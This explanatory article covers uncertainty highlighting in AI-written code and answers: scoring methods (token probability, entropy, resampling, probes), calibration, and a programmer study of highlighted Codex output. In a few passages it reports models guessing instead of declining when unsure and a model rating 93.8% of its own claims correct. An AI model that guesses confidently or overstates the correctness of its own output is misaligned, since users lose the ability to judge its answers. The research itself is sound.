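# Highlighting uncertain text in AI-generated code and search answers: effects on users

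## What is uncertainty highlighting, and what would count as success?

Uncertainty highlighting marks the doubtful parts of AI-written text or code with colour, shading or an underline so readers can check them first. Designers use it mainly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, AI search engines and coding assistants. These models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the style of an answer gives readers little help in finding mistakes.

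Suppose someone asks such a system about Lake Geneva and gets this answer: "Lake Geneva lies between Switzerland and France, covers about 580 square kilometres and reaches a depth of 210 metres." Most of this is true, but the lake is about 310 metres deep. The wording doesn't reveal the error, so a careful reader would have to look up every claim. If the interface shades "210", the reader can look up only that number. This works only if the shading falls on the incorrect figure and the reader acts on it.

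### How a score becomes a mark

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the system draws one token from that distribution. The probability of the token drawn at position *i*, P(token *i* | prompt, tokens 1 to *i* − 1), is its generation probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) treats this number as a local measure of the model's uncertainty that an interface can show directly to users.

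The simplest design marks every token whose generation probability falls below a threshold. The table applies a threshold of 0.5 to parts of the Lake Geneva answer. The probabilities are invented, and each entry counts as one token, although a real model might split a number into several.

| Token | Generation probability | Correct? | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.97 | Yes | No |
| covers | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |
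| 580 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| 210 | 0.42 | No | Yes |

The mark on "210" is useful because the figure is wrong, but the mark on "covers" is a false alarm. The model could have written "spans" or "occupies" instead, so the probability was spread over all of these words. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same problem in code. A programmer can give a new variable almost any name, so whichever name the model picks will have a low generation probability, and a programmer may mistake the mark for a sign of a bug. Highlighting can also miss errors. If the model had given "210" a probability of 0.93, the interface would have left it unmarked.

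Moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. At 0.9 the interface would shade the correct "580" as well, and at 0.2 it would shade nothing. Designers can also mark longer spans, such as a phrase or a line of code, and can replace generation probability with another score, such as a prediction of which tokens a programmer will edit.

### Where the idea came from

Software marked suspicious text long before language models became common. Spell-checkers underline misspelt words, and code checkers such as pylint flag undefined variables and syntax errors. These tools check text against a dictionary or the rules of a programming language, so a mark usually points to a real violation. They are much weaker on errors of substance, because a program can follow every rule of its language and still compute the wrong thing.

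Handwriting recognition is a closer precedent because it also produces text that may be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite work by Lank and colleagues, who found that users could miss recognition errors entirely. Highlighting the errors slowed users down and lowered the error rate.

An early version for language models was an option in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, to highlight tokens with high or low generation probability. In 2022, two interview studies asked programmers about AI coding tools. Vaithilingam and colleagues found that people struggled to read and debug the suggestions of GitHub's Copilot, particularly long ones, and wanted the tool to highlight uncertain code. Sun and colleagues showed programmers a design with a wavy line under doubtful code. The programmers also wanted alternative versions of the code, a reason for the doubt, and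 several levels of uncertainty. When Vasconcelos and colleagues began their own experiment, they knew of no study that had measured whether highlighting based on generation probability helped users.

### Why the problem has not gone away

Models have become far more capable since then, but several of the best still tend to guess when they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall across fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures this tendency as a hallucination rate. The rate varies widely between models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for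 Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, that leaves 42, and at a rate of 11%, about 5 of them got a wrong answer. A model with the same 58 correct answers and a rate of 59% would give about 25 wrong ones. The rate does not estimate how often everyday answers are wrong, because the firm deliberately made the test hard by removing questions that had become too easy for the models. It does show that a reader cannot count on a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know.

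### Four possible outcomes

Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a page in its design guidance, recommends marking tokens that had a low probability of being generated, to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and should be tested with the system's actual users. Designers need to decide what would count as success before they run that test.

Any piece of AI output is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts it or does not. That gives four outcomes:

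| | User accepts it | User rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Highlighting is supposed to prevent overreliance, but it can cause underreliance when a mark on correct text leads someone to delete it or waste time on it. Underreliance can be the more common error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with AI advisers. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

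Researchers do not fully agree on the terms. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the definition behind the table as common, but notes that the literature has not defined appropriate reliance well. Some researchers use a stricter test, in which people give their own answer, see the AI's answer, and then may revise theirs. This lets the researchers count only the cases where the two answers disagreed, and check whether people switched when the AI was right and kept their own answer when the AI was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 asked for a first answer in this way. The procedure fits poorly with AI-written code, because programmers use the AI to get a draft to start from. In the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, programmers saw the AI's code from the beginning. The simpler table is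 therefore the practical choice for most work on highlighting.

### Why less trust is not the goal

A display meant to reduce overreliance has not necessarily succeeded if users trust the AI less or agree with it less often. The following invented counts show why, using a user who sees 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, under four different displays.

| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
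|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| Marks that spread general doubt | 56 | 12 | 68 | 64 |
| Marks that fall on the errors | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Marks that reassure | 76 | 17 | 93 | 79 |

Agreement with the AI and overreliance both decrease with the second and third displays, but only the third is an improvement. With the second, the user becomes more suspicious of everything, and so catches 4 more errors but also rejects 16 good answers.

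The last row is the awkward one. This user accepts more of everything and misses one more error than before, yet makes more appropriate decisions overall. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs the user accepts, and *r* the share of wrong outputs the user rejects, then

share of appropriate decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

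When *p* is high, the first term dominates, and anything that makes people more compliant will raise the total.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their experiment did not use highlighting, but the measurement problem is the same. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The share of appropriate decisions was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, but the gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. The first group followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and the second 77.4%. When the AI was wrong, the first group overrode it 43.8% of the time and the second only 35.4%. The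 evidence for that last drop is weaker, since the four groups in the full experiment did not differ detectably on the cases where the AI was wrong, but there is no sign that the extra information helped people spot errors. Both groups also did worse than someone who followed the AI every time, who would have scored 75%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how often a person follows the AI from how well that person can tell one case from another. Highlighting has to improve people's ability to tell cases apart. If it only changes how often they follow the AI, a general warning or reassurance at the top of the page could have the same effect.

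### What studies measure

Final accuracy is the most common outcome, reported in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It measures what matters most to an employer or a patient, which is whether the finished work is right. It also captures a possibility that the table of four outcomes omits, that a person who rejects a wrong figure may replace it with another wrong one. But the car-price experiment shows that accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to catching errors. Measured accuracy also depends on how the work is marked. Vasconcelos and colleagues scored code by the share of unit tests it passed. These are short programs that check whether code returns the expected result. In one task, deleting a single stray zero was enough to pass every test, even though the code still failed in a case the tests did not cover. Small studies can also miss real effects. Even with 240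 participants, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 percentage points or more between displays, so a null result from a few dozen people is weak evidence of no effect.

Agreement with the AI becomes informative once researchers separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. The overall figure, which 8 of the reviewed studies report, cannot distinguish the second display in the invented example from the third. The separate figures correspond directly to overreliance and underreliance, and they are the most useful numbers a study can give for judging highlights. But as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person who accepts an answer may have reached the same conclusion independently, and a count of acceptances includes those people along with the ones who deferred to the AI.

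Programmers seldom accept or reject generated code as a whole, so Vasconcelos and colleagues also tracked which tokens survived, meaning that the programmer did not change them, delete them or comment them out. If marked tokens survive less often than unmarked ones, programmers are probably editing where the marks are. One still needs the tests to judge whether those edits were necessary.

Task time means little without a measure of accuracy. A good highlight should shorten the search for an error, so faster work can mean success, but it can also mean that people glanced at the marks and skipped everything else. Slower work is also ambiguous, since the handwriting users whom Lank and colleagues studied slowed down and made fewer errors. Time limits can also hide how long people needed. Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped each task at ten minutes, so anyone who would have needed fifteen counts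 as having taken ten.

Some studies record verification, meaning whether the user ran a test, opened a source or made another search. Highlighting is meant to direct this behaviour, and measuring it can reveal an effect even when final answers do not change. If the highlights are accurate, the ideal user checks less overall but checks the right places, so whether the checks fall on errors matters more than how many there are.

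Finally, nearly all studies have people rate how much they trusted the system, how confident they felt, how useful the marks were, and how demanding the work was. These ratings matter for a product because people will switch off a display they find irritating, but they are weak evidence about reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with self-reported reliance accounting for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A display that lowers trust ratings may therefore barely change what people do.

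## Which score decides what gets marked?

Marks can only be as good as the score used to place them. Their quality can be measured by precision, the share of marked spans that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong spans that are marked. An interface that shades every word has perfect recall but doesn't help the reader. Precision can be perfect even when most errors are missed, as when the only shaded span is a wrong date and nine other errors stay unmarked.

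### Token probabilities and entropy

Rarer words usually take several tokens, and the interface has to combine their generation probabilities into one score. Multiplying them would make long words look doubtful merely because they are long. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives a word of *n* tokens the score

uncertainty = 1 − exp( (1/*n*) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token *n*)] ).

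Suppose a model writes the name "Rachmaninoff" in three tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.95 and 0.99. The average logarithm is −0.557, which corresponds to a probability of 0.573, so the score is 1 − 0.573, or about 0.43. The model chose the composer at the first token. The other two tokens only completed the name, but they pull the score below a threshold of 0.5, so the name stays unmarked. Using the lowest probability instead would give a score of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, and the name would be marked. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) compared such rules for lines of code. The minimum gave better raw estimates than an average, but the difference nearly disappeared after the scores were rescaled.

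Generation probability looks only at the token the model wrote. Entropy looks at the whole distribution from which that token came:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over every possible next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Another option is the gap between the two most likely tokens. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement*, compute uncertainty as 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂), with *p*₁ and *p*₂ the two highest probabilities.

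Two invented cases show how these scores can differ on which token is more doubtful. In both, the model writes a token with a probability of 0.5.

| Rest of the distribution | Generation probability | Entropy | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival with 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Fifty rivals with 0.01 each | 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.51 |

The first row could be a choice between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" in a program, where one of the two is a bug. The second could be the name of a new variable, where any of the fifty alternatives would work. Entropy ranks the variable name as more uncertain, while the gap score ranks the operator as more uncertain.

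Entropy still carries information about errors. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the open model DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B attempt 164 short programming problems. In 46 failed solutions, they found the token where the code first departed from the correct logic. The right token was often the model's second or third choice. Median entropy was 1.26 at these 46 tokens and 0.03 at the 2,889 others.

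Despite this apparent separation, marking tokens by entropy would produce many false alarms. A quarter of the other tokens had an entropy above 0.34, so an interface that marked everything above that value would shade about 720 of them. Even if it caught all 46 wrong turns, its precision would be only 6%. A designer also could not reuse one threshold for every model. He and colleagues found that about 13% of tokens had an entropy above 1.2 for the smallest of their nine models, compared with less than 10% for the rest.

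Both projects use the scores to trigger automatic repair. The software tries other tokens at the doubtful point, so a false alarm wastes some computing time. Kong and colleagues improved program repair with a method that located faulty tokens with an average accuracy between 0.589 and 0.695. In a display for people, each false alarm takes up the reader's attention.

### Why an unlikely word can be right and a likely one wrong

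Generation probability measures how predictable a token was from the text before it. Truth is only one of the things that make a token predictable. A correct word looks doubtful when other words would have done as well, as with "covers" in the Lake Geneva answer or the name of a new variable. For this reason, Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested an edit model, which predicts what programmers will change.

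Errors with high probability are harder to catch, because no threshold will expose them without also marking most of the correct text. The model can give a false belief a high probability if it is common in the training data. Errors also make later errors look safe, since the model computes each probability given everything it has already written. Once a program has taken a wrong turn, the lines that follow may be likely given that turn. In the code that He and colleagues examined, 87% of the wrong turns came at the start of a line, where the model settles what the line will do. A highlight based on probability may therefore mark only the first word of a faulty passage.

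### Repeated samples and stated confidence

One way around the problem of wording is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers by meaning. If the answers describe Lake Geneva in different words but all give the same depth, the depth counts as stable, whereas depths of 210, 310 and 280 metres would count as unstable.

For code, Gros and Devanbu used a simpler comparison. They generated one program at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and five more at temperature 0.8, which allows variation. A token from the first program that also appeared in three of the five variants got a confidence of 3/5. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it compares text rather than meaning, so a renamed variable counts as a disagreement. Resampling also multiplies the computation needed for every answer, and it cannot detect an error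 that the model repeats each time.

Prompting the model to rate its own confidence takes less computation. Gros and Devanbu had each model reread its program and give every line a confidence score between 0 and 1. GPT-4o returned a usable list about 96% of the time, using an average of 432 output tokens. However, models can rate their own work very favorably. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-14B whether its own claims were correct, and it predicted "True" for 93.8% of them. When scores hardly vary, a threshold can barely separate the claims that should be marked from the rest.

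### Probes on internal states

While a language model writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict errors from these numbers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a probe to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or other entity. The entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, which avoids the dilution that averaging caused in "Rachmaninoff".

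SpanUQ, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, finds the spans as well as scoring them. Its training labels come from resampling. For each of about 20,000 prompts, the researchers generated one main answer and 20 varied ones. A language model acting as judge split the main answer into short claims and checked whether each varied answer supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The label is

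contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples).

If 12 samples contradict a claim, 4 support it and 4 don't mention it, the label is 12/16, or 0.75. The probe learns to predict this number from the hidden states of the main answer alone. The model then needs to generate only one answer to a user's question, and the probe adds less than 3% to its response time.

The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong span a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SpanUQ reached 0.939 on Qwen3-14B and between 0.908 and 0.944 across five models. But these results count a claim as wrong when most samples contradicted it, which is what the probe had learned to predict. In a fairer test, five people judged 2,000 spans for factual accuracy and found 18.6% of them wrong.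 Removing the 20% of spans with the highest SpanUQ scores lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%.

Those error rates also give the precision and recall an interface would have had if it had marked that fifth. SelfCheckGPT, in the table, compares ten samples and gives the whole answer one score.

| Score | AUROC on labels from resampling | Precision on human labels | Recall on human labels |
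|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 51% | 55% |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 32% | 35% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.808 | 29% | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 27% | 29% |
| Marks at random | 0.5 | 19% | 20% |

When people judge the facts, SpanUQ stays well ahead, but SelfCheckGPT falls behind token entropy. SelfCheckGPT's high AUROC is probably due in part to the labels, since its scores and the labels are both based on disagreement between samples. Even with SpanUQ, about half the marks would be false alarms.

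Zhang and colleagues report that 22.3% of the spans with high disagreement were factually correct, while people judged 5.8% of those in the group with the least disagreement wrong. The model repeats these latter errors consistently, so a probe trained on disagreement is not trained to flag them. The system also needs a separately trained probe for each model and access to that model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial services.

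### Calibrated estimates for code

Precision and recall depend only on how a score ranks the spans and where the threshold lies. Calibration also depends on how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 lines a 70% chance of being right, about 70 of them should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting estimates into bands, such as 60 to 70%, and averaging the difference between estimated and actual accuracy. However, a tool that gives every line the same estimate, equal to its overall accuracy, can have an ECE of zero even though its scores don't distinguish good lines from bad ones.

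Gros and Devanbu therefore rely mainly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They compare it with the score of a lazy forecaster who always gives the average rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the method / Brier score of the lazy forecaster).

If 20% of lines need changes, always predicting 20% gives a mean squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A method with a skill of 0.2 would have an error of 0.128, a fifth less. A negative skill means the estimates are worse than always predicting the average rate.

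To find out which tokens were wrong, Gros and Devanbu gave 1,775 programming problems to GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. GPT-4o's programs passed all the tests on 46% of the problems and Qwen's on 34%. For each failure, the researchers used two stronger models to search for the smallest change that would make the program pass, and fell back on a reference solution where one existed. They counted every token that the repair changed as wrong. After dropping failures without a repair, they had about 1,360 problems for each model. The table gives their results for whole lines. "Rescaled" means they used labelled examples to fit a two-parameter correction to the raw estimates.

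| Score | AUROC, GPT-4o | Raw skill, GPT-4o | Rescaled skill, GPT-4o | Rescaled skill, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Five resamples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

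Token probability does badly here, although He and colleagues found a large difference in entropy. One likely reason is that the two teams counted different tokens as wrong. He and colleagues looked at the first wrong token, where uncertainty is high. The model-written repairs to GPT-4o's programs changed 74 tokens on average, so most of the tokens counted as wrong came after the first mistake and may have been predictable from it.

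The probes' lead depends on training them on similar problems. Gros and Devanbu also trained them on three of the four problem collections and tested them on the fourth. RepoCod, a collection of functions from popular GitHub projects, is the closest of the four to everyday programming. On GPT-4o's code for RepoCod, the better probe had a rescaled skill of only 0.08, compared with 0.19 for resampling and 0.03 for stated confidence. On HumanEval+, a collection of short exercises, stated confidence reached 0.36 and resampling 0.01. A team choosing a score for a coding tool would have to test it on code like its own.

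### What preference training does to confidence

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding the kinds of answer that people rate more highly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes models before this step as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and says that the later training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

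*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one explanation, "preference collapse", in which training towards the preferred answer concentrates probability there and takes it away from alternatives that may also be correct. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. The version of Llama 2 trained on preferences was more sensitive to how a question was phrased than the original version, which was already well calibrated on individual phrasings.

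Training on tasks with checkable answers, which developers use to improve reasoning, has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested several models on mathematics and found an ECE above 0.3 for all of them, a gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The models were already overconfident before this training, and it made them more so.

As a result, a highlighting threshold chosen for one model can fail on another. If training pushes most probabilities close to 1, a threshold of 0.5 will mark very little. Rescaling can correct the probabilities, but it leaves the order of the spans unchanged, so it cannot help when right and wrong tokens have become equally probable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites 2023 work which found that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probability in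 models with this training. Stated confidence also does better in the raw results for GPT-4o, at −0.18 against −0.34 for token probability, but both are worse than the lazy forecaster.

### Which services still return token probabilities

Designers of commercial products are increasingly unable to use token probabilities to decide what to mark. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities, the form in which these services report token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave them out of any request that uses reasoning. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

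*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025, as a way to build more reliable applications. About a year later, a developer asked on Google's developer forum why they had stopped working in the newest models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. The developer could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignores the log probability setting and always returns an empty field (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*).

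Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still compute token probabilities and train probes on its hidden states. A product that uses a closed model can ask it to state its confidence or sample repeated answers, but not always with the settings that Gros and Devanbu used. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not accept a custom temperature. The product can also feed the closed model's output through a small open model. Gros and Devanbu did this with Qwen models for the GPT-4o probes in the table above, because they had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states.

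### Why marks become less reliable as models improve

Suppose a long answer contains 200 spans and 5% of them, or 10 spans, are wrong. A detector that catches 60% of the wrong spans and falsely marks 10% of the right ones will mark 6 wrong spans and 19 right ones. This means 6 of its 25 marks are correct, a precision of 24%.

Now suppose a better model gets only 1% of the spans wrong and the detector stays the same. It catches 1.2 of the 2 wrong spans on average and falsely marks 19.8 of the 198 right ones, so only about 1 mark in 18 is true. The reader sees almost as many marks as before, but most of the errors that justified them have gone. In general, with *w* for the share of spans that are wrong, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of right spans that the detector falsely marks,

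precision = *w* × *r* / (*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *f*).

The invented detector is roughly as good as the best one in the SpanUQ comparison. When SpanUQ marks a fifth of the spans, it catches 55% of the wrong ones and falsely marks 12% of the right ones. Its precision (the share of marks that fall on wrong spans) is 51%, largely because the test had a high error rate of 18.6%. If the same detection rates held for a model with 1% of spans wrong, about 1 mark in 23 would fall on a wrong span.

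Such marks would still be informative, because a marked span in the invented example is about five times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. But a reader who checks 18 marks to find one error may well stop checking. To keep precision at 24% when the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the detector would have to mark only about 2% of correct spans, down from 10%. Detectors therefore have to improve as models do, or designers can limit marks to the kinds of question on which a model still errs often, such as the difficult factual questions on which some of the best models guess.

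### Where to set the threshold

The human judgements in the SpanUQ test show how many false alarms a designer must accept to catch more errors. The figures below are calculated from the error rates Zhang and colleagues report for the spans left after removing the most doubtful 20%, 40% and 60%.

| Share of spans marked | Precision | Recall | Errors left unmarked per 1,000 spans |
|---|---|---|---|
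| 20% | 51% | 55% | 84 |
| 40% | 35% | 75% | 47 |
| 60% | 27% | 86% | 25 |

Marking 400 of every 1,000 spans instead of 200 catches about 37 more errors and adds about 163 false alarms. Marking another 200 catches only 22 more errors and adds 178 false alarms.

The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does. If checking a span takes one minute and reliably reveals any error, and a missed error wastes twenty minutes later, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, so the designer should mark every span with an estimated risk above that level. If a missed error wastes three hours, the threshold drops to about 0.6%. This calculation works only with calibrated estimates, and a raw token probability of 0.95 does not mean that the token has a 5% chance of being wrong.

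## Do highlights help programmers correct AI-written code?

Weighing the effort of checking code against the harm of missing an error only makes sense if programmers look at the highlighted code and fix the errors there. In a study first released in February 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether they do. Thirty programmers corrected faulty programs with two kinds of highlights and with none. Highlights based on generation probability did not help them. They worked faster when the highlights marked tokens that earlier programmers had changed than when they were based on generation probability, but the study was too small to show whether more of their code ended up correct.

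### The programs and the participants

The faulty programs came from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. In June 2022, the researchers gave it exercises rated "easy" on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. From fifteen candidate exercises, they chose three for which Codex had produced a useful but imperfect answer.

Each participant corrected all three programs, one without marks, one with generation-probability marks and one with edit-model marks. The researchers randomised the task order and which display went with each program. Nobody saw the same program twice, so the analysis had to adjust for differences between people and between tasks. Participants could run their code and a set of unit tests at any time, and had up to ten minutes for each task.

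All 30 participants worked for a large technology company in the United States and had written Python before. Half had more than five years of Python experience, and 16 had never used an AI code completion tool.

### Building the edit model

Before the main experiment, nine other programmers corrected the Codex programs, also using unit tests to check their work. Six of them worked on each program. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed, deleted or commented out at least one of its characters. For example, if five of the six deleted a token, its edit probability was 5/6, or about 0.83.

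The "model" was therefore a tally that could score only the tokens in these particular programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept it this simple because they wanted to know, before training a larger model, whether such marks would have any effect.

The researchers marked every token that at least four of the six people had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three programs. Lowering the threshold to three people would have changed whether a single token was marked. To mark about as much text in the other display, they set a generation-probability threshold of 0.694, which marked 205 characters. A software bug wrongly left two tokens unmarked and marked three others, but four of these five were within 0.007 of the threshold.

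Although the totals matched, the marks fell in very different places.

| Task | Errors in Codex's program | Generation-probability marks | Edit-model marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number: check whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5 | Many syntax errors and a wrong function name, but sound overall logic | Missed the obvious errors and fell on some correct tokens | The obvious errors and a block of unnecessary code |
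| Base 7: write a whole number in base 7 | An extra 0 in every result | Correct words such as "if", "else" and "return" | The extra 0 |
| Most Common Word: find the most frequent word that is not on a banned list | "List" instead of "list", and a misused function called "fromkeys" | "fromkeys", a comment and some correct code | "List" and "fromkeys" |

Most of the edit-model marks were in Ugly Number, which needed the most repair. The generation-probability marks tended to fall where the code could have continued in several ways, such as at the start of a loop, a comparison or a new variable name.

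### Time, accuracy and effort

The table shows the average for each display. The last column shows the probability of seeing differences at least this large between the three displays (two for the usefulness ratings) if the display had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Measure | No marks | Generation probability | Edit model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
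| Time per task, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | 0.009 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | < 0.001 |
| Rank among the three tools (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 0.068 |

People were about 58 seconds faster with edit-model marks than with generation-probability marks (p = 0.003). The comparison with no marks matters more to a designer deciding whether to add highlighting at all, but the evidence there is weaker. Edit-model marks saved about 40 seconds compared with no marks (p = 0.066). They had a clearer effect on typing, with participants adding 38% fewer characters than without marks (p = 0.010). Generation-probability marks made no detectable difference to time compared with no marks (p = 0.511).

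The ten-minute limit makes all of these figures harder to interpret. It cut off 70% of participants when they had no marks, 70% with generation-probability marks and 44% with edit-model marks. About 17 of the 30 finished in time with the edit model, compared with about 9 with each of the other two displays. The averages imply that those who finished took roughly seven and a half minutes both with the edit model and without marks, so the edit model lowered the average time mostly because more people finished. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the limit hid part of the benefit, which is plausible because it cut off more people with the other two displays.

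The time limit also explains why even experienced programmers failed so many tests on easy exercises. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished in time passed every test, whichever display they had, so the share of tests passed on these tasks mainly measures whether people finished.

On Ugly Number, by contrast, participants who finished in time passed all the tests when they had no marks, but only 50% with edit-model marks and 33% with generation-probability marks. The marks may have encouraged some people to stop too early. But only 8 to 11 people tried this task with each display, and fewer finished, so one or two participants could have produced the pattern.

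The overall difference in accuracy is just as uncertain. If each participant passed either all the tests or none, the margin of error on the difference between two displays would be about plus or minus 25 percentage points. Accuracy was 12 points higher with the edit model's highlights than with no highlights, a difference that could therefore reflect a large benefit or none.

Participants rated the usefulness of the edit-model marks at 3.92, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. One complained that a mark did not show whether to delete the code, add something or change the whole line. The rankings probably depended more on the programs than on the marks, since each person saw each display with a different program. Some ranked a display first simply because the code shown with it had worked.

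### What the marks changed in people's edits

To see whether highlights changed which code people edited, Vasconcelos and colleagues tracked which of Codex's tokens remained at the end of each task. With the edit model's highlights on, people kept 35.3% of the marked tokens and 87.1% of the unmarked ones. Most of that gap would have existed without highlighting, because the edit model marks the tokens that people tend to change. The researchers therefore checked, in the condition without highlights, how often people kept the tokens that each method would have marked.

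| Tokens selected by | Survived when marked | Survived when the display had no marks |
|---|---|---|
| Edit model | 35.3% | 53.5% |
| Generation probability | 73.9% | 76.8% |

Marks raised the share of the edit model's selected tokens that people edited from 46.5% to 64.7%, an increase of 18 percentage points. Nearly all of these tokens needed changing, so this is good evidence that accurate marks direct people to errors they would otherwise have missed or not reached in time. Marking the tokens selected by generation probability increased edits to them by only 3 points.

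Most of the tokens with generation-probability marks were correct. People could have damaged the programs by changing these tokens, but they mostly left them alone. One participant remembered a mark on every second or third line and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". People who ignore the marks also ignore the useful ones, such as the mark on "fromkeys".

The survival rates give no sign that marks draw attention away from the rest of the code. People seem to have edited unmarked code about as often as they would have without marks. Unmarked tokens survived 87.1% of the time with the edit model, compared with 79.3% for all tokens in the display without marks, but the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. The published rates imply that these made up about 23% of the tokens, and that the remaining tokens survived about 87% of the time in both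 displays. This calculation is approximate because slightly different numbers of people did each task with each display. The researchers also had not planned the token comparisons in advance.

### An error with nothing to mark

In the Base 7 program, the edit model highlighted only the 0 that Codex had wrongly added to every result. This highlight has perfect precision and recall because the 0 was the only faulty token. Deleting it was enough to make the program pass every unit test.

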